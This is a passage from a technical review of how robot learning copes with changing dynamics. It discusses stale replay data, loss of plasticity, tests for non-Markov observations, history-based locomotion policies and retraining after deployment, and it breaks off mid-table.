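Long returns also have drawbacks. They vary more from run to run because they add up more random outcomes. If the robot computes them from a replay buffer, they also reflect several actions chosen by an older policy and several steps of dynamics that may have changed since.

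### Stale data

Data from old dynamics can mislead a robot even when it is estimating a single number. Suppose a wheeled robot takes 900 friction readings on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, then 100 more after the floor gets wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3. The average of all 1,000 readings is 0.75. With sensor noise of 0.1, the usual formula gives this average a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.003$. But the average is 0.45 above the current coefficient, an error more than 140 times as large as the standard error.

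A robot that uses only its last 100 readings estimates 0.30, with a standard error of 0.01, once all 100 are wet. After only 50 wet readings, its estimate is still 0.55. A 10-reading window would already give about 0.30 by then, but with a standard error of 0.03.

The readings have a standard deviation of 0.18, when the sensor noise alone should give 0.1. A robot that checked this could detect that something had changed, but the standard error doesn't reveal it, because its formula uses only the assumed noise and the number of readings.

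A replay buffer has the same problem on a larger scale. At 100 steps per second, a buffer of a million transitions holds almost three hours of experience. Ten minutes after the floor gets wet, only 6% of the stored transitions come from the wet floor, so an algorithm that samples the buffer uniformly still trains almost entirely on dry-floor data.

Iten and colleagues proved a general version of this result for robots that learn a model of their dynamics. Their theory uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every combination of state and action. Let $f_n$ be the true dynamics in episode $n$, $z$ a state and action, and $\mu(z)$ the model's prediction from the data of episodes $m$ to $n-1$. With high probability, each component of the prediction satisfies

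$$|f_n(z) - \mu(z)| \le \beta\, \sigma(z) + \xi \sum_{s=m}^{n-1} \lVert f_{s+1} - f_s \rVert$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty $\sigma(z)$, multiplied by a safety factor $\beta$. It shrinks as the robot collects data near $z$. The second term adds up how much the dynamics changed over the episodes in which the robot collected the data, which is those episodes' share of the variation budget. Its multiplier $\xi$ grows with the number of episodes the robot keeps.

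The model's uncertainty, $\sigma(z)$, does not reflect drift because it depends only on where the robot took its measurements, not on the measured values. Two contradictory results at the same $z$ lower $\sigma(z)$ exactly as much as two that agree. Collecting more data can therefore lower $\sigma(z)$ while the model's error grows.

The remedy is to keep less data. Iten and colleagues tested two methods. R-OMBRL empties the data store at regular intervals, and SW-OMBRL keeps a sliding window of the most recent episodes. Both plan with the learned model and add a bonus for actions whose outcome is uncertain, so the robot keeps exploring. The drift term needs no bonus because it is the same for every policy.

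In their bound on dynamic regret, keeping four times as many episodes halves the term due to too little data but multiplies the term due to drift by eight, ignoring slower-growing factors. If the robot keeps every episode and the dynamics change at all, the bound grows faster than the number of episodes, so it guarantees nothing.

The experiments fit the theory. In a simulated pendulum task, the motor's maximum torque started to fall at episode 10 and dropped to half its original value. The method that trained on all its data kept losing reward at a steady rate, while both methods that limited their data recovered. The same pattern appeared in larger simulated bodies, including a four-legged ant and a humanoid, where neural networks replaced the Gaussian process. All methods performed about equally until the motors began to weaken, and then the one that kept all its data fell behind.

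They also tested R-OMBRL on the physical race car that was learning to park. The maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14. By episode 30, R-OMBRL could park the car, but the method that used all the data could not. The test covered six runs of one maneuver on one car, but it shows that the problem exists outside simulation.

The main practical difficulty is choosing how much past data to keep. The team tuned this for each task, from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker, but a deployed robot would not know the right number in advance. All the tests used motors that weakened over time, whereas some changes reverse. If a wet floor dries, a robot that has discarded its dry-floor data has to collect it again.

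### Networks that stop learning

Deleting old data may not be enough, because the network can lose its ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but forgets the old one.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. They trained a simulated ant robot with PPO and changed the friction between its feet and the ground at intervals. The ant got worse over time instead of recovering after each change. PPO has no replay buffer, so data stored from earlier friction settings cannot explain the decline.

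The likely cause is that long training leaves a network less able to learn. Some units end up outputting zero for every input, so they no longer contribute or adjust, and the remaining weights grow large. Dohare and colleagues kept the ant learning by regularly replacing a small share of the least useful units with new random ones and penalizing large weights.

Later results are mixed. The neural network versions of R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL include soft resets, which move all the weights 20% of the way toward new random values at set intervals. Iten and colleagues found that the size of this step strongly affected performance, so some of the advantage in their neural network experiments may come from refreshing the network rather than from deleting old data. The pendulum experiment with a Gaussian process is cleaner evidence for deletion, since that model has no network weights that could lose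 plasticity. In the mushroom-collecting experiments by Tang and colleagues, however, memory helped more than techniques for preserving plasticity.

### Telling the failures apart

All these failures can produce the same learning curve, in which reward plateaus or falls. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) notes that the usual performance measures also cannot distinguish them from more ordinary problems, such as sparse rewards.

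An engineer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If a policy that receives past observations does much better, the present observation was probably not enough. If training only on recent data helps, the older data were probably stale. If a new network learns more from the same data than the old one, the old one has lost plasticity. But each comparison takes at least one more training run, which is expensive on a physical robot.

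Mysore's Markov violation score needs only recorded observations and actions. It measures how much the past improves predictions of the next observation, in two stages:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of 200 decision trees, predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. Subtracting its predictions from the true observations leaves the residuals, the part it could not predict.
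2. Two linear models try to predict the residuals. One uses only the present observation and action, and the other also uses the two before them. Both train on the first 70% of the recording and are scored on the rest.

With $E_M$ for the mean squared error of the model without history and $E_H$ for the error of the model with it, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{E_M - E_H}{E_M}$$

with negative results set to 0. If history reduces the error from 1.00 to 0.58, the score is 0.42. The random forest comes first so that complicated but Markov dynamics, such as the swing of a pendulum, do not look like an effect of history.

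Mysore tested the score on six simulated tasks with PPO, SAC and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. SAC could not run on two of the tasks, which left 16 pairings of task and algorithm. Each pairing had six levels of sensor noise and ten runs per level, for a total of 960. The noise carried over from step to step:

$$z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ ranged from 0 to 0.9. A higher $\alpha$ means past observations contain more information about the present error.

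When the robots trained with this noise, reward was significantly lower at $\alpha = 0.9$ than at $\alpha = 0$ in 13 of the 16 pairings. In a separate test, Mysore added the noise to recordings from robots that had trained without it, and checked whether the score rose with $\alpha$. It did so in 7 pairings, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. These five pairings show the range, with the last column giving the rank correlation between the score and $\alpha$:

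| Task and algorithm | Reward at $\alpha = 0$ | Reward at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner), SAC | 8,920 | −42 | +0.70 |
| CartPole (pole balanced on a cart), PPO | 500 | 53 | +0.55 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker), PPO | 2,587 | 227 | +0.07 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), SAC | 2,574 | 432 | −0.72 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −166 | −1,191 | −0.76 |

The score can therefore fall while the problem gets worse. Mysore attributes this to the random forest learning the noise pattern along with the dynamics, which removes the pattern from the residuals. Mysore expects this mainly in tasks with few sensor readings and very regular movement. But the number of readings cannot fully explain it, because the score worked for CartPole, which has 4 readings, and fell for SAC on Walker2d, which has 17, the same number as HalfCheetah.

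Mysore acknowledges that some of the reward losses may come from the strength of the noise alone. Noise with a higher $\alpha$ is stronger as well as more persistent, because the errors build up. At $\alpha = 0.9$, its standard deviation is about 2.3 instead of 1.

It is also unclear whether the sensors had any noise at $\alpha = 0$. The published paper describes uncorrelated noise, but Mysore calls this condition clean in an earlier version. The perfect CartPole score of 500 suggests there was no noise, because the task ends when the pole tilts by 12°, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 radian (57°) would hide that tilt. If so, the experiment shows that noisy sensors hurt learning, but not that losing the Markov property caused the harm.

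The CartPole repair is more convincing because it involves no noise. Mysore hid the two velocities, leaving only the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the score rose from 0 to 0.42. An ordinary PPO policy then earned 43 out of 500, while a policy that also received the two previous observations earned 500. With the velocities visible, both policies earned 500, so the extra history did not help when the score was 0.

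However, the score of 0.42 came from recordings of a trained policy. Recordings of a random policy scored 0.002, even though the velocities were just as hidden. A score near 0 is therefore weak evidence that the sensors are adequate, especially early in training.

History improves predictions whether the hidden quantity is velocity or a wet floor, so an engineer who sees a high score would still have to find out whether the robot needs a better sensor or its surroundings are changing.

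### Other tests

Mysore compared the score with two other detectors on the same kinds of recordings. A linear test of whether the past improves prediction rose with the noise in 3 of 16 pairings, and a method that searches for causal links between variables did so in none. The score again succeeded in 7, more than either of the others but still fewer than half.

Shi and colleagues (2020) developed a formal statistical test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. According to Mysore, the test does not assume a particular form for the data and comes with theoretical guarantees, which the score lacks. But it only gives a yes or no answer, and a good test with enough data will detect even a tiny violation. A robot builder also needs to know whether the violation is large enough to matter. The test is better suited to deciding whether the Markov assumption holds, and the score is better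 suited to comparing sets of sensors, if an engineer has first checked that the score works on that robot.

Another method, which Mysore credits to Allen and colleagues (2024), works during training. It estimates values with both short and long returns and measures the disagreement, called the lambda discrepancy. If the observation were a full state, the two estimates would agree once learning had settled. At the junction with two identical doors, however, one-step learning can rate the short route at 0.72 when its complete return is −0.9. The estimates can also agree when the observation is not a full state. In the two rooms, for example, both are 0 for a robot that flips a coin.

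Meng and colleagues suggest an even simpler sign that a task may be partially observed, which is that PPO beats SAC and TD3. This sign may be unreliable, because at the highest noise level in Mysore's results, PPO beat SAC only on HalfCheetah. SAC stayed slightly ahead on the other three tasks where both ran, including Walker2d, where Meng and colleagues first saw the usual ranking reversed.

All of Mysore's evidence comes from simulation, and it covers only hidden velocities and one kind of artificial noise. The underlying comparison also works on physical robots. When Hwang and colleagues calibrated a da Vinci robot, including earlier commands improved every model they tried.

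## Policies that infer hidden conditions from recent history

If past observations and commands help predict how a robot will move, a policy can use them to choose its actions. Training, usually in simulation, sets the numerical weights of the policy's network so that it learns which recent movements go with which hidden conditions. The policy can then adjust to a heavy load or a slippery floor without any further change to those weights.

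This approach suits walking robots because every step provides information about the ground and the load. If a command that normally swings a leg by 20° swings it by only 15°, the shortfall is evidence of extra weight, friction or a weak motor.

### What each kind of network can remember

The simplest method, stacking the last few observations, discards everything older, and a short stack can lower performance. Jeen and colleagues tested policies in six settings with hidden mass and damping. A policy that received its last four observations and actions scored lower than one with no history in five of the six. A recurrent policy with a 32-step memory matched or beat every other method in all six.

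A recurrent network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each step. In a common version, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new memory is a mixture:

$$h_t = (1-u_t)\,h_{t-1} + u_t\,\tilde h_t$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate based on the newest input, and the network computes the mixing weight $u_t$ at each step. If $u_t$ stays at 0.1, only 10% of an old memory remains after 22 steps, which is less than half a second at 50 steps per second. If $u_t$ stays at 0.001, the same decay takes 46 seconds. A GRU can in principle retain information for a long time, but it has to learn to do so, and training usually uses short stretches of experience.

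A transformer keeps a window of past steps and computes how relevant each one is to the present, so it can use an observation from ten seconds ago as directly as the latest one. It loses whatever falls outside the window, and the computation grows with the square of the window's length. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) reduces this computation by dividing the history into segments of 128 steps and reusing stored results from the previous segment. With six layers, the model can use information from at most 896 steps back, about 18 seconds. According to the paper, most walking controllers use only a few hundred milliseconds of history.

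How much memory a walking robot needs depends on the obstacle. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) compared policies with memories from 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds on a simulated ANYmal. Memory length made little difference on even slopes but mattered a great deal on steps, especially when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had already met. Under a steady sideways force of 50 newtons for five seconds, the policy with the longest memory strayed 35.5% less than the one with the shortest.

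With cameras, the best history length also depends on the robot's speed. One second of images covers 0.5 m of ground at 0.5 m/s but 1.5 m at 1.5 m/s. The policy in *Beyond Fixed Visual History* (2026) combines images from several time spans, weighting them according to how the robot is moving. It succeeded in 78.4% of tests, compared with 58.2% for the best fixed history. On a physical quadruped, it succeeded in 23 of 25 trials.

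### Domain randomization

A network can learn what a slipping foot implies only if its training includes slippery floors. Domain randomization provides them by randomizing the simulator's physical conditions. In *RMA*, the friction coefficient ranged from 0.05 to 4.5, the payload from 0 to 6 kg, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. The simulator drew new values with probability 0.004 at each step, or about every 2.5 seconds, so the robot also practiced with sudden changes.

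The range of training conditions has to include those the robot will encounter. The Go2 policy trained with a constant body mass, for example, could not handle an extra 2.5 kg. But widening the range can make a policy cautious if it cannot tell the conditions apart, because it then has to use one behavior for all of them.

Suppose again that a fast gait earns 1 per step on hard floor and nothing on sand, while a careful gait earns 0.6 on both. If 30% of training is on sand, the fast gait averages 0.7 and is the better choice. If the share rises to 50%, the fast gait averages 0.5, so the policy learns to walk carefully everywhere. A policy that could recognize the floor would switch gaits and average 0.8 at that same 50% share.

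*RMA* makes this comparison in simulation, with test conditions that vary over slightly wider ranges than in training. A policy without memory succeeded in 62.4% of runs, and the paper calls its behavior "very conservative". A policy that inferred the conditions from recent history succeeded in 73.5%, and one that received a summary of the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%. Inference therefore closed about 80% of the gap between the policy without memory and the one given the summary.

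Wide ranges also make learning harder at the start, since a robot that can barely stand learns nothing from the steepest stairs. Lee and colleagues therefore favored terrain that the robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time, and made it harder as the robot improved. Policies trained on uniformly random terrain did much worse.

### Teacher and student

A history input and a varied simulator may still not be enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a network with a 20-step memory directly by reinforcement learning, it never learned to cross a slope or a step. The reward gave it too little guidance to learn walking and the interpretation of its own movements together. Their solution was to separate the two:

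1. A teacher policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's ordinary readings, it receives facts that only the simulator has, including the friction, the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and any outside push. Part of its network compresses these facts into a short list of numbers, the summary $\bar l_t$. The rest computes the action $\bar a_t$ from the summary and the ordinary readings.
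2. A student policy receives only proprioceptive readings (the robot's sensing of its own joints and body motion), including those from the last two seconds. It controls the simulated robot, while the teacher computes what its own action and summary would have been at each moment.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its action $a_t$ and summary $l_t$ closer to the teacher's, by reducing

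$$\lVert \bar a_t - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar l_t - l_t \rVert^2$$

4. The student alone runs on the physical robot, with its weights fixed.

The student has to control the robot in step 2 because it would otherwise train only on the teacher's smooth walking and never learn to recover from its own mistakes. Students that copied only the teacher's actions did as well on slopes as those that also copied its summary, but they succeeded less often on steps.

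*RMA* simplifies the method by keeping the teacher's policy and replacing only the source of its summary. The simulator supplies 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. The teacher compresses them into a summary of eight numbers. A second network learns to estimate those eight from the last half second of states and actions. On the robot, this network updates its estimate about ten times a second, while the policy issues commands about 100 times a second.

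Estimating the summary is easier than estimating the 17 numbers because different causes can have the same effect. Extra weight and weak motors may both make the legs sag, and if both call for the same correction, the policy doesn't have to distinguish between them. In the simulated comparison, a version that estimated the physical quantities directly succeeded in 56.5% of runs, a lower rate than the policy with no memory.

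One weakness of the method is that the teacher never has to act under uncertainty. Suppose the teacher would step left under one condition and right under another, and the student's recent history fits both equally well. The student then minimizes squared error by stepping straight ahead, which may be wrong in both cases. The teacher also never acts just to gather information, so the student has no such behavior to copy. This probably matters little for walking, since ordinary steps reveal the friction and load anyway. It would matter more for a robot that should take a second look before driving toward a possible wall.

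### Results outdoors

Lee and colleagues trained their student policy only on rigid ground, then ran it on two generations of ANYmal in mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. In forest tests it never fell, and it crossed moss at 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s for a conventional controller. It also controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. With a 10 kg load, 22.7% of the robot's weight and also absent from training, the robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm.

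To find out what the student had inferred, the team trained another network to reconstruct the friction from the student's internal values. On a wet whiteboard, the friction estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped, and it rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The student's memory is also two seconds long, so the estimate probably recovered when the slip dropped out of that memory.

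The *RMA* policy ran on a smaller quadruped, the Unitree A1. The robot had no failures on sand, mud or tall vegetation. It succeeded in 90% of trials over an oily patch with plastic wrapped around its feet, 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% going down the stairs of a hiking trail. It could also carry 12 kg, which is its own weight and twice the largest load in training. Without the inferred summary, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it failed to move forward.

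Both robots were blind and inferred their surroundings from touch, which is too late to avoid some dangers. Lee and colleagues note that their robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to, and that its gait is "fairly conservative" because it has to feel its way.

The same idea works outside walking. *Few-Shot Adaptation to Non-Stationary Environments via Latent Trend Embedding for Robotics* (Fujii, Kameda and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that grasps set quantities of food. Portions that look identical can differ in weight because moisture and density vary. As an extra input, the network takes a short list of numbers that describes the current batch. For a new batch, the robot makes 5 to 10 grasps, and a search then finds the list that best explains the measured weights. The network's parameters stay frozen, so it cannot forget earlier batches, but someone or something has to weigh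 the food from each grasp.

### Added loads and restricted legs

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from the robot's surroundings to damage in its own body. The policy takes a description of the robot as input, including its trunk mass and how far each joint can move. A separate network estimates the changeable parts of that description from the last 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The estimates were most accurate with a memory of about 50 steps, and longer memories helped little or made them worse.

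Tests of the system used a physical Go2 weighing 15.7 kg. In some trials, software restricted the three joints of the front right leg to 30% or 10% of their normal range. In others, the robot carried one or two battery packs of 2.5 kg each. Each policy had ten trials per condition, and a trial ended in failure if the robot fell or a joint moved too fast.

| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation | Mean distance without | Mean distance with |
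|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg at 30% of its range | 20% | 80% | 1.0 m | 2.4 m |
| Leg at 10% of its range | 0% | 30% | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% | 0.8 m | 1.8 m |

The robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with adaptation and 5 of 40 without it, so adaptation clearly helped. How much it helped in any one condition is less certain, because a gap as large as 70% against 30% would occur by chance about 18% of the time even if both policies were equally good. The team also restricted a leg or added a load while the robot was walking. The estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds, after which the robot used the restricted leg as a crutch, or lowered its body and kept its feet on the ground longer to support the load.

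The system still failed in seven of ten trials with the most restricted leg and in half of the trials with a 5 kg load. Training had included up to 7 kg of added mass, so the 5 kg load was not unfamiliar. Differences between the simulator and the robot may have caused those failures.

The comparison also probably overstates the value of inference. The policy without adaptation had learned to rely on an accurate description of its body, but in these trials it was always given the description of a normal Go2, which was wrong. A policy trained without a description might have done better, as the earlier Go2 policy trained with varied loads did with 2.5 kg. Li and colleagues compared their policy with one that maps history directly to actions, which generally did worse, but they made this comparison only in simulation.

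### Missing sensor readings

Memory can also compensate for failed sensors. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained PPO policies to control a simulated two-legged runner, one-legged hopper, two-legged walker and four-legged ant. They compared a network without memory, several recurrent models and several transformers, first with all sensors working and then with random sensor failures.

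The sensors belonged to three groups, each of which might share a cable or power supply. At each step, a working group failed with probability 0.55 and a failed one recovered with probability 0.9. Individual sensors failed with probability 0.01 and recovered with probability 0.9. A sensor delivers readings only when both it and its group are working, so the share of time it is available is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.01+0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.55+0.9} \approx 0.61$$

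The team trained each policy for a million steps with eight random seeds, then ran 100 test episodes. With all sensors working, the network without memory often earned the highest return, because the observation already contained nearly everything it needed. When sensors failed, every policy did worse. A standard transformer then had the highest median return on all four bodies, while most of the recurrent models did little better than the network without memory, or did worse. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that a transformer can skip missing readings and use the last good one, whereas a recurrent network has to carry its memory through every gap.

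They also proved a limit on the average loss. If sensor $i$ is available for a share $u_i$ of the time and its readings have average size $h_i$, the expected loss of return is at most

$$\frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma} \sum_i (1-u_i)\,h_i$$

$L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its readings, and $L_Q$ measures how sharply the value changes with the action. Smooth policies therefore lose less. But the proof covers only policies that act on current readings alone, so it doesn't explain the transformer's advantage.

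With a recovery probability of 0.9, the failures that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues call persistent last only 1.1 steps on average, and about one group outage in a hundred lasts more than two steps. The policy also received a flag for each missing reading. The experiment therefore shows that memory helps with frequent, brief and clearly marked gaps, but not whether it helps when an encoder fails for the rest of the day or keeps sending a plausible wrong value.

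The result also doesn't settle which network is best. Jeen and colleagues dropped 20% of the observations in simulated tests and found the reverse, with a GRU outperforming a transformer. Training collapsed when they used transformers throughout their system. They trained on a fixed set of recorded data, whereas PPO collects new data as it learns, and this difference may matter as much as the type of memory.

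### Beyond the training range

The main objection to all these methods is that they can infer only conditions similar to those in training, and that even a correct inference is of little use if the policy hasn't learned how to respond. The robot that mistook a loss of wheel power for a wet floor is an example of the first problem.

The most careful evidence for the objection comes from Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, who trained a Go2 to walk along narrow beams with loads of 0 to 8 kg. They compared policies with different information about the load. One recurrent network estimated the body's mass, balance point and resistance to rotation. Another passed on whatever features of the recent past had proved useful in training. These are the simulated success rates with 8 kg on the robot's left side, on a beam 8 cm wide:

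| Information about the load | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Estimated mass properties | 62.0% |
| True mass properties | 78.6% |
| Features from history | 91.7% |
| Features from history and estimated mass properties | 95.3% |

A policy given only recent history did better than one given only the true mass properties, so the history must contain other useful information, perhaps about how the robot is swaying or how its feet are gripping.

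At 10 kg, beyond the training range, success fell from 95.3% to 69.8% for the combined policy and from 91.7% to 57.8% for the policy that used only history. Mass estimates also became less accurate, but better estimates would not have been enough, because a policy given the true mass properties also got worse at 10 to 12 kg. A version that observed the beam through a camera, as a physical robot must, succeeded less than half the time at 12 kg on every beam width.

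The robot's physical limits may explain some of this decline. The manufacturer rates the Go2 for about 10 to 12 kg, and Ren and colleagues did not train a policy on heavier loads to show what the robot could have achieved. The physical robot also did better than the simulated results might suggest, crossing a 15 cm beam with either 9 kg on one side or 11 kg spread evenly. These were the heaviest loads with which it succeeded, so they don't show how often it would succeed.

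Supporters of wide training reply that the range of simulated conditions was too narrow. If conditions vary enough, they argue, no fixed response works for all of them, so the network has to learn a general way of finding out what its body can do. LocoFormer is their strongest example. Liu and colleagues trained it on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their masses, joints and motor settings. The policy kept its memory from one attempt to the next, even after a fall, and was trained on the combined reward from all attempts. An early attempt that revealed how the body moved could therefore increase the reward from later ones, which gave the policy a reason to gather information that a student trained to copy a teacher lacks.

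They then tested it in simulation on models of ten real robots that had not been part of training. The score is the average progress toward a goal, with 1 as the maximum:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| GRU with the same training | 0.37 |
| Transformer with a 64-step memory and a description of the robot | 0.78 |
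| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 |

In another test, with the ranges of the physical conditions doubled, the simulated robots stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt. Physical robots running the same policy walked on three legs when one knee was locked, which had not happened in training, and switched from rolling to walking when their wheels were locked.

These results show that training on a wide range of generated robots can prepare a policy for far more than a list of known robots. They are weaker evidence that the policy can adapt to any robot or fault. The ten test robots were new, but they belonged to the same broad families as the generated ones and followed similar design principles. Training had also varied the joints' limits, and a locked knee is an extreme case of a limited joint. The locked-joint demonstrations are individual examples, with no success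 rates given.

Training has to cover a hidden condition's effect on the robot's movements and the response that works, but it doesn't have to include the same cause. Lee and colleagues' simulator had no mud, yet a foot stuck in mud affects the leg much as a foot caught on a step does, and lifting it higher helps in both cases. This also explains why a few extra kilograms can be harmless on open ground but disastrous on a narrow beam, where the robot has little room to correct a slightly wrong response.

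An engineer can therefore prepare a policy for more conditions by adding varied effects to the simulator, without modeling every cause. This fails when the simulator cannot produce the effect or when the robot needs a movement that training never rewarded. A longer memory will not teach the policy that movement, so its weights have to be updated.

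## Learning again after the conditions have changed

After deployment, a robot can update its policy's weights directly. It can also adjust a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use the model to find better actions.

The robot has to find out whether conditions have changed and which of its old data still apply. It also has to learn from little new experience, because a robot with a broken leg cannot train for months, as the *RMA* policy did in simulation.

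### Preparing a network for fast updates

Meta-learning trains a network in advance so that it can later learn quickly from less new data. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration on a physical robot.

Ordinary training looks for model weights $\theta$ that predict well on average across all training conditions. Their meta-training looks for weights that predict well after one small update:

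1. Take a short stretch of recorded experience and split it in two.
2. Adjust the weights by one gradient step on the first part, which has $M$ steps:

$$\theta' = \theta + \psi\, \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \log p_\theta(s_{m+1} \mid s_m, a_m)$$

3. Measure how well the adjusted weights $\theta'$ predict the second part, and change the original weights $\theta$ to improve that prediction.

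The gradient step makes the model assign a higher probability to what happened, and $\psi$ sets the step's size. Suppose a model has a single weight, the distance a robot moves per command. The weight is 10 cm, but on sand the robot moves only 6 cm. In the simplest version of this update, a $\psi$ of 0.1 lowers the weight to 9.6 cm and a $\psi$ of 0.9 lowers it to 6.4 cm. In a large network, a big step can make other predictions worse, so meta-training looks for starting weights from which one step helps.

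After deployment, the robot updates the model from its latest experience at every time step. It uses the updated model to compare many possible action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and resets the weights to $\theta$. It needs no change detector because it updates the model at every step, whether or not conditions have changed. Each update uses only a short window of recent data, 16 or 32 steps in the simulated tests, so old data soon stop affecting the model.

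The physical robot was a small six-legged machine with two motors, each driving the three legs on one side. An external computer sent it ten commands a second. The team recorded about 30 minutes of random movement each on carpet, styrofoam and turf. On these surfaces, the robot followed paths about as well with the meta-learned model as with an ordinary model trained on the same data.

The robot then had to walk with a leg missing, cross a slope, pull a load, and cope with an error in its measured position, none of which had occurred in training. The meta-learned model did much better than both an ordinary model and an ordinary model that made the same kind of update at every step. The second comparison shows that the improvement came from the prepared starting weights and not from updating alone.

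Resetting the weights at every step means that a robot that has lost a leg must adapt to the loss again each time, and it never learns more about its new body than it can from one window of data. A follow-up, *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018), keeps the updates from one step to the next and stores separate weights for each condition, adding a new set when needed. It outperformed the resetting method in simulation.

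Meta-learning can also prepare the policy itself to adapt. Song, Yang and colleagues used it on a physical quadruped in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (2020). The robot adapted its walking policy to changed dynamics with less than three minutes of new data.

### Retraining on half an hour of data

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and retrained the policy for one new condition at a time. Their robot, the TRON 1, weighs about 19 kg and walks on two legs that end in points, so it has little to balance on. Its original policy was trained with at most 3 kg of added weight and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. The team wanted it to walk with 15 kg on its torso and, separately, on an oil-coated plastic sheet.

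The method has four steps:

1. A policy and a dynamics model train together in simulation. The model predicts the next sensor readings from the last 16 steps. A second part of it predicts quantities that the reward depends on but the robot cannot measure, such as its forward speed.
2. The physical robot walks in the new condition for about 30 minutes in total, under 20 different policies. These come from different stages of training, and some have random noise added to their actions.
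3. The new data tune the part of the model that predicts sensor readings.
4. PPO retrains the policy entirely inside the tuned model, without using the robot.

The team collected data from many policies because a model is reliable only for movements similar to those in its data. A model trained on data from a single finished policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the simulator. In a simulated test with 40,000 steps of data each time, the retrained policy scored 0.15 when the data came from one policy, 0.42 when it came from 50 and 0.90 when it came from 320.

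The policy could still learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so the team limited each practice run to 100 steps, or two seconds. The model also makes several predictions at each step, and the reward falls when they disagree. In simulated low-friction tests, the full method succeeded 93.6% of the time. Without the penalty for disagreement, success fell to 77.6%. With practice runs of 1,000 steps, it fell to 12.6%, because small prediction errors build up.

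On the physical robot, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil.

Retraining very probably helped. If the policies were equally good, gaps this large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time with the load and 1% of the time on the oil. The success rates are much less certain, because a policy that works only 55% of the time would pass five trials in a row about once in twenty attempts.

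The original policy was also a weak comparison, since both conditions lay outside its training range. The team tested stronger alternatives in a second simulator:

| Policy | Success with 15 kg | Success at low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, narrow training range | 3% | 54% |
| Wide training range | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range, with conditions inferred from history | 70% | 95% |
| Trained in a simulator with estimated load and friction | 96% | 0% |
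| Retrained inside the tuned model | 97% | 99% |

With the policy trained over a wide range of conditions, the loaded robot crouched deeply and walked on its knees, which the team counted as failure. The policy based on estimated load and friction failed at low friction because the estimated friction coefficient was 0.89 and the true value was 0.25. In each condition, one of the simpler methods came within about four percentage points of the tuned model. The tuned model's main advantage is that it worked in both conditions without anyone having to specify which physical property had changed.

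The team also knew that conditions had changed, and they kept the load or oil the same during data collection and testing. Collecting the data takes half an hour of walking, so a delivery robot that puts down its load after ten minutes would never finish. Even if the change is permanent, the robot has to walk for that half hour in conditions where its original policy keeps failing. Dai and colleagues chose policies they expected to remain controllable, but they list safe data collection as future work.

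### Learning from each step as it arrives

In streaming reinforcement learning, the robot updates its policy after every step, using only the data from that step, which it then discards. It has no replay buffer that could fill with stale data, and it doesn't have to stop for retraining. But single experiences are noisy, and one large update can ruin a working policy.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a simulated ANYmal that had already learned to walk to a goal. Conditions stayed the same for 500,000 steps. Then a rear leg stopped responding, the floor became slippery, or the goals moved 3 m to one side, and the robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt.

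The team compared several ways of limiting the updates. Adam, the standard optimizer in deep learning, did poorly. A newer optimizer, AdaptiveObGD, shrinks steps that are likely to overshoot. The team also tried it with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and can help it stay able to learn. The table gives the highest success rate during the 1.5 million steps, with the average in parentheses:

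| Method | Stuck leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
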